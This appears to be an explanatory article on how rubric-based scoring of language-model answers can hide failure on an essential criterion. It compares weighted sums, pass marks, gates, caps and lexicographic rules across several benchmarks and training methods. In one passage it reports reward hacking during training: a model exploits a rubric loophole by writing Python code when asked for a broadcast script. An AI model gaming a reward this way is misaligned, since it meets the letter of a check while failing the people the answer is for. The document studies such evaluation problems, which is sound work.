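# How rubric scores can hide failure on the one criterion that matters

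## What a rubric score is and how it can hide a failure

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Each criterion states one requirement, and the grader usually decides only whether the work meets it. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays and presentations. Since about 2023, researchers and AI companies have also used them to grade the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these evaluations add up the verdicts and report a single score. An answer can therefore get a high score by meeting all the other criteria, even if it fails the one that determines whether anyone can use it.

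### From an answer to a set of verdicts

Some work needs no rubric because a test suite can check whether a program runs correctly, and an answer key can check a sum. No one can write such a check for a legal memo or a reply to a worried parent. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call these tasks non-verifiable, meaning that success on them can't be reduced to something a program can test.

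Instead of using a rubric, evaluators can ask a person or a strong model for one overall mark, as early evaluations of LLMs largely did. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), many evaluators switched to explicit criteria because a single mark gave little insight into why a model had succeeded or failed, and because models such as GPT-4 had become good enough to apply the criteria. Lists of criteria can be very long. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations.

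Physicians cannot also grade every answer of every new model against such a list, so evaluators use another language model, the LLM judge. In the Autorubric software, the judge receives the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "met", "unmet" or, rarely, "cannot assess", with a sentence or two of explanation. A rubric of twenty criteria takes twenty calls. The judge is instructed to assess each criterion independently and disregard the overall quality of the answer, so that a good impression on one point doesn't affect the verdict on another. Other designs put the whole list into one call and have the judge return true or false for each criterion.

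Some criteria describe a mistake, such as recommending a dangerous drug. The judge still reports whether the answer does what the criterion describes, so "met" means the answer made the mistake. An answer that mentions the drug only to warn against it does not meet the criterion.

Suppose a user writes that their father has crushing chest pain and is sweating heavily. The rubric for this question has twenty criteria. One, worth 10 points, is that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance now. This criterion is essential, meaning that an answer that fails it is unusable for its purpose, whatever else it gets right. The other nineteen are worth 5 points each and cover things like having the father sit down, asking about his medicines, explaining what may be happening and keeping a calm tone. Answer A meets all nineteen but never mentions an ambulance. Answer B tells the user to call one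 at once and meets twelve of the nineteen. Assume the judge assesses every criterion correctly.

### From verdicts to one number

Someone has to choose a rule, called the aggregation, for turning twenty verdicts into a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how rubrics work when developers train models on them, treats this choice as separate from the choice of criteria, which set what the judge checks. The wording of a criterion doesn't determine the aggregation, and the study scored the same medical criteria, word for word, in three ways. It summed the points, sorted the criteria into groups that counted only if every criterion in the group was met, and had the judge read the whole list and give the answer one mark from 1 to 10.

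The usual choice is the weighted score. Each criterion *i* has a weight $w_i$, its points, which are negative if the criterion describes a mistake. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the points available. The points available don't include the penalties, so that an answer without mistakes can reach 100%. A negative score counts as zero.

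The ambulance rubric offers 10 + 19 × 5 = 105 points. Answer A earns 95 and scores 90.5%. Answer B earns 10 + 12 × 5 = 70 and scores 66.7%. Answer A could lead to the father's death, yet it scores about 24 percentage points higher. A penalty would not necessarily change this. If the rubric also deducted 10 points for advising the user to wait until morning, and answer A gave that advice, it would still score 85/105, or 81.0%.

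This is called compensation, where success on some criteria makes up for failure on another. An answer that calls the ambulance but omits two 5-point courtesies also scores 95/105, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell it from A.

Equal weights make a serious failure easier to hide. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer that names the wrong capital of France outscores one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Unequal weights help, but the scale limits how much. The instructions for *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, have rubric writers choose weights between −3 and +3. They reserve +3 for a criterion "without which the response is fundamentally flawed or incomplete" and give +1 to a "nice-to-have" detail, so three such details can make up for one fundamental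 flaw.

### When a pass mark protects a criterion

One might hope that a demanding pass mark solves the problem. Whether it does is a matter of arithmetic. Divide every positive weight by their total, so that the weights sum to 1, and leave penalties aside for now. An answer that fails criterion *j* and meets every other criterion scores

$$1 - w_j$$

and no answer with that failure can do better. If the pass mark is *t*, the failing answer can still pass whenever $1 - w_j$ is at least *t*. So the pass mark enforces criterion *j* only if

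$$w_j > 1 - t$$

At a pass mark of 80%, an essential criterion needs more than a fifth of the total weight. The ambulance criterion has 10/105, or 9.5%. With the other nineteen criteria left as they are, it would need 24 points before answer A failed, and 36 before answer B overtook it:

| Points for calling an ambulance | Share of total weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |
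| 24 | 20.2% | 79.8% | 70.6% |
| 36 | 27.5% | 72.5% | 73.3% |

Even in the last row, both answers fall below the 80% pass mark. Making A fail and ranking B above A require different weights, and B fails in either case.

The condition also limits how many criteria a pass mark can protect. At 80%, each protected criterion needs more than a fifth of the weight, so there can be at most four, and those four would leave less than a fifth for everything else. In general, the number must be smaller than $1/(1-t)$. A higher pass mark raises the limit, but a mark of 91%, which would fail answer A, would also fail the answer that includes calling the ambulance and omits two minor points. With twenty equally weighted criteria, the pass mark must be above 95% to enforce any one of them, and an answer then has to meet all twenty to pass.

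The limit doesn't apply to penalties, because they are not part of the total that sums to 1. A rubric writer can attach a 22-point penalty to any number of mistakes, and each one alone lowers an otherwise perfect answer to 83/105, or 79.0%. A penalty that large is enough on its own to make the answer fail.

Even a rubric designed to give essential criteria more weight can hide a failure on one of them. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, sets its weights so that, within a category, one violation of an "ultra important" criterion outweighs up to five violations of merely important ones. But the rubric has 129 criteria, and when all of them apply, the heaviest, the accuracy of the final calculation, carries 10.36% of the weight. A workbook with wrong final figures and no other fault would score 89.64%. The weights guarantee only that 10.36% loss,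 though the typical loss is probably larger because a wrong calculation will often break other criteria too.

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work tasks and half for command-line computing tasks. For each rubric, they calculated how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails only the core criterion with the least weight. The average was 95.0%, but this figure depends on how broadly "core" was defined. A criterion counted as core if most of a panel of five experts simulated with GPT-5.5 voted it essential, and core criteria held 83.5% of the weight on average. When nearly everything counts as core, the lightest core criterion is bound to have little weight. The researchers also found a problem that does not depend on the threshold for "core". In 10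 of the 48 rubrics whose criteria could be ranked by the panel's votes, the criteria that the panel thought less essential tended to have more weight.

### Three places where a failure disappears

The score of a single answer can hide a critical failure. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) describes a seven-module rubric that gives medical safety one sixth of the weight. An answer with no marks for safety and full marks elsewhere would get 83.3%. The researchers therefore record critical failures separately, so that disqualifying errors do not get "averaged away".

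Averaging over many tasks can also hide a failure, even when each answer is scored properly. HealthBench applies the weighted formula to each question and then takes the mean over all questions. Imagine a model that faces a hundred emergencies like the one above. In ninety it meets all twenty criteria, and in ten it omits only the ambulance. Its average is 99.0%. If evaluators give each of those ten answers a zero instead, the average falls to 90.0%. But a second model that always calls the ambulance and always misses two minor criteria averages 90.5%, almost the same as the model that left ten patients without help. To see the difference, a reader needs the number of answers that failed the essential criterion, which no change to the scoring of individual answers can provide.

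Finally, the rubric may omit the essential criterion. Without the ambulance criterion, answer A scores 95/95, while B drops to 60/95, or 63.2%. Aich and colleagues rightly class missing criteria and badly set weights as separate faults, because changing the weights cannot fix a missing criterion. A judge told to rule on one criterion at a time has nowhere to record the omission. Chen and colleagues argue that any list of criteria creates this blind spot, because directing a judge's attention to some qualities also lets the judge ignore the others.

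Partial gaps are harder to spot than complete ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces a model's answer to a real medical prompt in which the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, roughly a page of text. The answer meets a criterion that requires it to mention 911, but a frightened person may not read that far, and the training rubrics in the study had no criterion against burying the decision. The researchers also inserted an unwarranted high-risk test into answers to 300 clinical cases. The average score did not fall, because no criterion forbade needless tests.

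### Three views of what to do

Researchers and examiners disagree about how to combine the verdicts, and their positions fall into three camps.

Defenders of weighted scoring would still add up the scores but correct the weights, because partial credit shows how much of the work is good and a cruder rule would lose that information.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that a plain weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", so an answer can make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting nonessential ones. Defenders of gates therefore want failure on an essential criterion to fail the whole answer.

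Defenders of holistic judgment want a competent judge to read the whole answer and give one overall verdict. They argue that quality is not a sum of parts, and that this judge can notice a fatal omission that nobody thought to list in the rubric.

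## The case for weighted scores with partial credit

The argument for partial credit is strongest on hard tasks, where nearly every attempt fails. All-pass scoring counts a task as done only if the work meets every criterion. If no model does that often, all of them score near zero, even if their abilities differ greatly. Defenders of weighted scoring want to know how much of the work each model got right, so they accept that success on some criteria can offset failure on others.

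### Telling failing models apart

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 changes to real software projects. Experienced engineers wrote both the requests and the weighted checks that grade the solutions. Four of the seven models tested earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, the same four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. Partial credit also separated two models on *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a Mac. Each completed two of the 140 tasks (1.4%), but one scored 12.9% with partial credit and the other 8.9%.

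*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, scores each task on an average of 27 checkpoints instead of using its predecessor's pass/fail scoring. Pass/fail gave the same mark to an agent that made no real progress and to one that finished most subtasks but missed a final verification step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also calls an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks meaningfully better than one that completes a single subtask, though it recommends partial credit for tasks where partial completion is "possible and valuable". An accountant can take over a spreadsheet that is 80% finished, but an otherwise complete answer to someone whose father has chest pain is of little use if it doesn't say to call an ambulance.

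Partial scores can also make failures look closer to success than they are. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), agents passed 52% to 66% of the checks on tasks they failed, with Claude Opus 4.7 near the top of that range and Kimi K2.6 at the bottom. The researchers describe the stronger agents as having almost solved the problem, which seems generous, since an agent that passes 65% of twenty checks still fails seven. In *MacAgentBench*, some checkpoints only confirm that the agent left existing files alone, so agents that can't do anything useful still earn a few points. Vrdoljak and colleagues avoid this by rejecting any task whose checks give points to an untouched project.

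Partial credit is also supposed to show where a model fails. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) contains 1,100 questions in law and finance, with rubrics written by 182 professionals, and groups the criteria by the skill each one requires. On criteria about international corporate tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. That gap would help a tax lawyer choose between the two models far more than an overall average would.

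However, this information comes from the verdicts on individual criteria, which an evaluator can keep no matter how the scores are combined. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, calculates both a task pass rate and a partial-credit score from the same checks. Diagnosis is therefore a good reason for writing separate criteria and publishing the verdicts, but not for adding them up.

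### What one wrong verdict can do

Judges make mistakes, and adding up scores across criteria limits how much each mistake affects the result. In PRBench, two experts who graded the same answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The best LLM judge's kappa with the experts was 0.605. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models grade the same research reports, the models agreed on 78.5% of criteria.

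Suppose a judge is much better than that and gets 95% of its verdicts right, with errors that are independent of each other. A perfect answer to a question with twenty criteria then passes all of them with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

All-pass scoring would fail this perfect answer almost two-thirds of the time. With equal weights, it would score 95% on average, typically varying by about five percentage points. Over hundreds of questions, most of that variation averages out. Such errors pull high scores down and low scores up, but on average they don't change the order of the models, so the ranking can still be right.

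But the sum limits the damage from a wrong verdict for the same reason that it hides a real failure. The formula receives only "met" or "unmet". If the ambulance criterion carries 9.5% of the weight, "unmet" lowers the score by 9.5 percentage points whether the answer omitted the instruction or the judge overlooked it. Any rule that lets a real failure on this criterion decide the result would also let a judge's error decide it.

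Evaluators could give less weight to verdicts the judge is unsure about. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) criticizes equal weights because they let an uncertain verdict influence the score as much as a confident one. Weighting by confidence should make the total more reliable, but it could also reduce the weight of an essential criterion just because that criterion is hard to judge.

### A signal for training

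Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, receives a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sixteen answers per question and compared each reward with the group's average. If all sixteen answers get zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. When only 2% of answers meet every criterion, all-pass scoring gives all sixteen a zero about 72% of the time ($0.98^{16}$). Weighted scores will usually differ across the sixteen answers, so the model can start learning from the question much earlier.

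Their rubrics sort criteria into four tiers with fixed weights:

| Tier | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Critical facts or safety checks |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Common mistakes; the answer earns the weight by avoiding them |
| Important | 0.7 | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity |
| Optional | 0.3 | Helpful style or extra depth |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total so that rewards are comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. They also point out that right-or-wrong rewards, such as those for mathematics, are this formula with a single criterion. Adding up the verdicts therefore takes a method that already works for checkable answers and extends it to questions where quality has many parts.

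A weighted sum can still give a high score to a response that misses an Essential criterion. The researchers told the model that wrote their medical rubrics to label a point "Essential" only if a response without it would be "invalid". One of their example questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two Essential criteria, three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. One Essential criterion is to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. A response that never states this dose fails to answer the question, but if it meets all the other criteria, it gets 4.3/5.3, or 81.1% of the maximum reward.

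In another experiment, they trained one model only on the Essential criteria and another on full rubrics. The first scored 34.9% on a set of HealthBench questions and the second scored 37.2%. This suggests the lesser criteria help training, but HealthBench also uses a weighted score over many criteria, so it rewards breadth. The experiment can't show which model left out fewer essential points. Removing the tier labels raised the score to 38.8%, so the labels did not improve it.

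### How three benchmarks set and add points

HealthBench, PRBench and PaperBench all use weighted scores, but the share of the total given to a single criterion varies widely. By the rule from the previous section, a pass mark of 80% enforces a criterion only if failing it lowers the score by more than 20% of the points available.

In HealthBench, physicians give each criterion between −10 and +10 points, and the score follows the weighted formula. Conversations have just under ten criteria on average. If a rubric had one 10-point criterion and nine 5-point criteria, the 10-point criterion would carry 10/55 of the weight, or 18.2%. An answer that failed only that criterion would score 81.8% and narrowly pass.

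Physicians writing a rubric can better protect a criterion by adding a matching penalty for missing it. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with hemophilia who keeps bleeding despite treatment. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of the clotting factor. It loses 10 if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. An answer that covers the fluids and the dose but never mentions getting help scores (15 − 10)/25, or 20%, compared with 60% without the penalty.

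Other weights in HealthBench are harder to defend. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some of the criteria for a question about neck pain from looking at a phone. An answer earns 6 points for advising the user to text less and call more, and loses 5 for not advising professional help if numbness develops or weakness gets worse. An answer that recommends calls but omits the warning therefore still gains a point from these two criteria.

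Benchmarks also differ on when they replace negative scores with zero. Ravichandran and colleagues do it for each answer, while Akyürek and colleagues average the scores first and replace only a negative average. Only the second method counts a harmful answer as worse than a blank one. If one answer scores 90% and another −50%, the first method gives an average of 45% and the second gives 20%.

In PRBench, an expert puts each criterion into one of six tiers, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chooses a number within that tier's range. Critically important criteria, which Akyürek and colleagues define as those without which a response would fail to address the question adequately, get 8 to 10 points. Important criteria get 4 to 7, and slightly important ones get 1 to 3. The negative tiers mirror these ranges. The median rubric has 16 criteria in finance and 17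 in law.

The published finance example is about how a bank should prepare for a shortage of cash. Its 17 criteria add up to 124 points, so a 10-point criterion has 8.1% of the weight, and an answer that fails one can still score up to 91.9%. An answer that fails all four 10-point criteria can still score 67.7%, well above the 51% that the best model averaged on the finance questions. The published legal example has at least ten criteria worth 8 points or more. With a pass mark of 80%, missing one criterion guarantees a fail only if that criterion has more than 20% of the weight, and at most four criteria can have that much.

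Rubric writers for PRBench also can't add the matching penalty that protects the emergency criterion in the hemophilia example, because the rules forbid redundant criteria. This keeps a model from losing points twice for the same mistake, which is sensible for measuring quality.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This branches into smaller requirements until each one is specific enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The judge grades only these final requirements, called leaves, and marks each one pass or fail. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, all the way up the tree.

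A leaf's share of the total is the product of its shares at each level. If a branch has 3 of the 10 points at the first level, a part of that branch has half the branch's weight, and a leaf has a quarter of that part, the leaf's share is

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 3.75\%$$

The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, an average of 416 each. In a rubric of that size, the average leaf has 0.24% of the weight. In the smallest rubric, which has 69 leaves, the average is 1.4%. A leaf would need an unusually short or heavily weighted path to reach 20%.

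The leaves cover three stages: the agent has written the code, the code has run, and the results match the paper. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching the results would be enough for a successful replication, but they include the earlier stages so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. The best agent in their main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%.

PaperBench does contain one gate. If the agent submits no script for running its code, it gets zero on every leaf in the last two stages. The effect varies widely between papers. Before weighting, those stages make up 94% of the leaves in one rubric and only 5% in another.

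| Case | Cost of failing the criterion | Best possible score after failing | Enforced by an 80% pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hemophilia example with matching penalty | 80% | 20% | Yes |
| HealthBench, imagined ten-criterion rubric | 18.2% | 81.8% | No |
| PRBench, finance example | 8.1% | 91.9% | No |
| PaperBench, average leaf in an average-sized rubric | 0.24% | 99.8% | No |

Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics should record which requirements depend on which others. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, does this in its partial-credit score, where failing a prerequisite also fails everything that depends on it. If six of ten equally weighted criteria depend on a seventh, a response that fails the seventh loses 70% of the points. Essential early steps therefore count for more than their own weight. But nothing depends on a final step, such as submitting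 the form, so a response that fails only that step loses just 10%.

### Giving essential criteria more weight

One reply to these examples is that the weights are wrong, and better weights do sometimes help. Yang and colleagues had a language model compare criteria in pairs and derived weights from its choices, which improved agreement with preferences between answers by up to 5.79% over equal weights. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how they were combined, and found no consistent gain from either a different weighting scheme or a tree. Neither result shows whether weights can protect an essential criterion, because if few answers fail it, a rule could handle those answers badly and barely change the average.

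Arithmetic gives a clearer answer. Suppose the evaluator wants every answer that meets the essential criterion to outrank every answer that fails it. With no penalties, the best failing answer scores $1 - w_j$, where $w_j$ is the criterion's share of the weight. The worst answer that meets it gets nothing else right and scores $w_j$. The ranking is therefore guaranteed only if

$$w_j > 1 - w_j, \quad \text{or} \quad w_j > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

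In the ambulance rubric, the other nineteen criteria are worth 95 points, so the ambulance criterion would need 96 to outweigh them. Answer A, which meets everything else, would then score 49.7%, and an answer that said only "call an ambulance" would score 50.3%. The criterion would work as a gate for ranking, because any answer that met it would outscore any answer that didn't. But this weighting gives up much of the benefit of partial credit. Each minor criterion falls from 4.8% of the weight to 2.6%, and one wrong verdict about the ambulance moves the score by 50 percentage points. The method also works for only one criterion per rubric, since two can't each have more than half the weight.

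Penalties aren't subject to that limit. But if an answer loses 105 points for failing to mention the ambulance, and the whole rubric is worth 105, it can't score above zero. The penalty then works as a gate, even though it is written as a weight.

Vrdoljak and colleagues argue for partial credit but don't rely on weights for essential properties. Their engineers can mark a criterion as a "blocker", and a solution that fails it can't score above a cap, for example 60%. With that cap, answer A falls from 90.5% to 60%, below answer B at 66.7%, and the minor criteria still count as usual. The score drops to zero if a solution fails one of the few conditions that a project's maintainers would never trade away, such as leaving the existing tests untouched. They use these rules because partial credit alone would let a change score well while missing an essential property.

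Heavier weights are useful when a criterion matters more than the others but success elsewhere can reasonably make up for failing it. When nothing can make up for that failure, the weight has to be so large that an explicit cap or gate would do the same job more clearly.

### A score for ranking models

Defenders of weighted scoring can reply to these objections that a benchmark score is meant to compare models over hundreds of questions, not to certify that any single answer is safe to use. Similarly, a school's average grade doesn't show that every pupil passed.

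The design of *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark of long research reports, fits this defense. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate mandatory criteria, with weights of 4 or 5, from optional ones, with weights up to 3, but add them all into one score. They acknowledge that an answer scoring 60% overall might have dangerous gaps in the core requirements or might be solid but lack polish. They recommend looking at the mandatory criteria separately when deciding whether to deploy a system.

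A benchmark built to rank models may have good reason to give an essential criterion little weight, because a criterion that every model meets doesn't help tell them apart. *MBABench-2.0* gives less weight to criteria that mainly check whether an agent preserved existing material, because its designers expect these to separate strong agents from weak ones less well. In one category, a "highly important" criterion normally counts for 2.94% of the final score, and a discounted one counts for 1.03%. The discounted criteria can still be essential, since damaging a client's existing figures could make a workbook unusable.

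So the defense is sound for ranking only if models with higher scores fail essential criteria no more often than models with lower scores. If a model leads on minor criteria but misses more emergencies, the ranking is wrong for anyone who needs emergency advice.

Readers also use rankings to decide what to trust, which Vrdoljak and colleagues describe as one of the purposes of benchmarks. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the medical assistant they tested, report that it averaged 0.68 on a difficult part of HealthBench, against 0.46 for GPT-5. They present such evaluations as support for building a trustworthy clinical assistant. Yet in their own hemophilia example, the assistant mentioned fluids but didn't tell the user to call for help, and scored −3/25, which counts as zero. Even if the average is correct and the assistant leads the ranking, a doctor deciding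 whether to rely on it in an emergency needs to know how often it makes that mistake.

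## The case for gates on essential criteria

In a weighted score, the instruction to call an ambulance is worth 10 of 105 points. Defenders of gates argue that an answer without this instruction should get no credit for meeting the other nineteen criteria.

### Why eight risks out of ten may not be worth 80%

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, applies this reasoning to every criterion in its Legal Agent Benchmark. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe one of the benchmark's 1,250 tasks, in which an agent reads the documents for a fictional $458 million acquisition and writes a memo on the contracts that a change of ownership would affect. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents, and the task counts as complete only if the memo meets all 57. They write that a report that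 finds eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". A missing risk could change the economics of the deal, force the lawyers to redo the analysis before closing, or come to light after closing.

Each issue accounts for four to nine of the criteria. If all criteria had equal weight, a memo that overlooked an entire issue but met every other criterion would score between 84.2% and 93.0%.

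The argument for gates is strongest when the reader can't see what is missing. If the memo listed two contracts as not covered, a lawyer could review those two and keep the rest, so partial credit would be fair. But if the memo omits two risks without any note of the gap, the lawyer has to reread every contract to find them, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, makes a similar argument about professional work in general. Each of the benchmark's 223 tasks contains a trap that an experienced practitioner would notice. In one, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for an engineer who has sued a former employer. If the plan includes feedback from colleagues, the engineer can claim in court that they conspired against him. Four well-drafted goals don't make up for including that feedback, because the engineer needs only one weakness to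 attack. Maloo adds that a thorough answer to the wrong problem is more dangerous than an obviously incomplete one, since people are more likely to trust it. Models that failed the benchmark's gate still met about half of the other criteria, so a weighted score would have given their answers substantial credit.

### Kinds of gate

Let $S$ be the weighted score, $v_i$ the verdict on criterion $i$ (1 for met, 0 for not met), and $E$ the set of essential criteria. In the ambulance rubric, $E$ contains only the criterion about calling an ambulance. Answer A misses only that criterion and has $S$ = 90.5%, while answer B meets it but misses seven lesser criteria and has $S$ = 66.7%.

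**All-pass scoring** multiplies all the verdicts together:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

For a criterion that describes a mistake, $1 - v_i$ replaces $v_i$. All-pass scoring gives both A and B zero, so it hides the difference between them as completely as a sum can.

**A gate on named criteria** multiplies the weighted score by the essential verdicts only:

$$S \times \prod_{i \in E} v_i$$

A gets zero and B keeps its 66.7%. The weight of the essential criterion no longer affects A's score, and a rubric writer can mark as many criteria essential as the task requires.

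Some benchmarks give no points for passing the gate. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, averages only the non-critical criteria once an answer has met all the critical ones. It treats critical criteria as basic constraints, not as progress. Under this rule, B would score 12/19, or 63.2%.

*CAP* (2026), a benchmark of browser agents, applies the same rule to a tree of criteria, where the gate's effect depends on its position. A failed critical criterion sets the branch directly above it to zero. If that branch is also critical, the zero continues upward; otherwise, it only lowers an average. If a rubric writer marks the ambulance criterion as critical but forgets to mark the "immediate advice" branch that contains it, an answer that fails the criterion gets zero for that branch but can still earn credit from the others.

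*PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents that edit PowerPoint slides, softens the rule to preserve more partial credit. It takes the average score on the critical criteria, $\bar{s}_{\text{crit}}$, and subtracts up to 0.3 for failures on the others:

$$\max\{0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1 - \bar{s}_{\text{non}})\}$$

A still gets zero and B gets 88.9%. But this works as a gate only when there is one critical criterion. With four, an answer that fails one and meets everything else scores 75%, because meeting the other three critical criteria partly offsets the failure.

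**A cap** limits the score of an answer that fails an essential criterion to some maximum $c$:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } v_i = 1 \text{ for every } i \in E \\ \min(S, c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 60% cap from the previous section puts B above A, but an answer that met the ambulance criterion and only ten of the nineteen lesser criteria would score 57.1%, below A's 60%. A cap limits the score of an answer that fails the essential criterion, but it guarantees the right order only if it is lower than the score of every answer that meets that criterion.

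Caps can also reflect how bad the failure is. *Vision2Code* (2026) asks models to write code that reproduces an image, and grades the result from 0 to 5 in four categories, two of them critical. Under its strict profile, a grade of 1.5 or less in either critical category caps the final score at 2.5. If the code produces no valid image, the score is zero.

**Essential criteria first, with the rest as a tie-break**, is a ranking rule. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026), a paper on ranking applicants, describes the general version, called a lexicographic rule, in which lower criteria matter only when all higher ones are tied. With two levels, each answer gets a pair of values:

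$$\left(\prod_{i \in E} v_i,\ S\right)$$

The evaluator compares the first values, and compares $S$ only if those are equal. B, with (1, 66.7%), outranks A, with (0, 90.5%). A still outranks an answer that gets nothing right, whereas a plain gate gives both zero. With this method, no single average can represent a model, so an evaluator has to report both how often its answers pass and how good they are otherwise. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach. A breach of a critical safety requirement raises a separate flag that no other rating can cancel, and the evaluator keeps the other ratings to analyze errors.

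**Groups of criteria that must hold together** are the mildest kind of gate. Each group $G_k$ earns its combined points, $W_k$, only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$\frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} v_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose the ambulance criterion is grouped with three lesser criteria, worth 25 points in total, and the other sixteen form four groups of four, worth 20 points each. A loses the 25 points for the ambulance group and scores 80/105, or 76.2%. B's seven omissions affect at least two groups, so B scores at most 61.9%, still below A, and scores zero if the omissions affect all five groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which uses this rule for training, acknowledges that whole groups can still compensate for each other.

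| Rule | Answer A (no ambulance) | Answer B (ambulance) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 90.5% | 66.7% | A |
| All-pass | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Gate on the ambulance criterion | 0 | 66.7% | B |
| Cap at 60% | 60% | 66.7% | B |
| Essential first | Fail, then 90.5% | Pass, then 66.7% | B |
| Five groups | 76.2% | 61.9% at most | A |

### Two gates in training

Two training methods from 2026 show how gates work in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from Huawei, presents a method called RLR3 for models that answer questions about images. Its rubrics divide criteria into essential ones, which any sound answer must meet, and additional ones. Each criterion gets a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, where anything below 0.5 is a failure and anything from 0.5 up to but not including 1 is partial success. RLR3 adds up the weighted scores and multiplies the sum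 by a "content mask":

$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if at least one essential criterion has } s_k < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if at least two essential criteria have } 0.5 \le s_k < 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer can therefore fall slightly short on one essential criterion and keep its reward, but not on two. Additional criteria affect the reward only when the mask is 1. A second mask sets the reward to zero if the model gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

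When a trustworthy reference answer exists, the method guards against bad gates by requiring the model that writes the rubric to check that this answer meets every essential criterion. If the answer fails a criterion, that criterion is wrong or unnecessary, and a gate on it would have given correct answers a reward of zero.

RLR3 also rescales the scores on each criterion within a group of answers before it applies the mask, to spread out answers that scored almost the same. This can change which answers pass. If scores on an essential criterion range from 0.4 to 1.0 within the group, an answer that scored 0.6 drops to 0.33 and fails a threshold of 0.5. That may be acceptable in training, which compares answers within a group anyway. A benchmark couldn't use such a gate, because an answer's result would depend on which other answers the evaluator graded with it.

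RLR3 beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. But the two methods differ in criteria and judging as well as aggregation, and no experiment removes only the gate, so the gain can't be credited to it.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) do run that experiment in *CARE*. During training, their method compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If a judge finds that the model has exploited a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script, so the model wrote Python code. The judge added a constraint that the script must be a broadcast script and not a program.

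The method enforces these added constraints with a veto. If $r$ is the share of all criteria met and $V$ is the set of added constraints, the reward is

$$r \times \prod_{i \in V} v_i$$

This is the gate on named criteria again, with equal weights. The Python script gets zero, whatever else it does well.

To test the veto, Li and colleagues trained one version of a small model with it and another in which the added constraints only counted toward the average. The version with the veto scored higher on all eight measures they report, all of them tests of answer quality or instruction following:

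| Benchmark | Constraints averaged | Constraints with veto |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-2.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Arena-Hard-2.0, adjusted for style | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| InfoBench, overall | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 63.4 | 64.4 |

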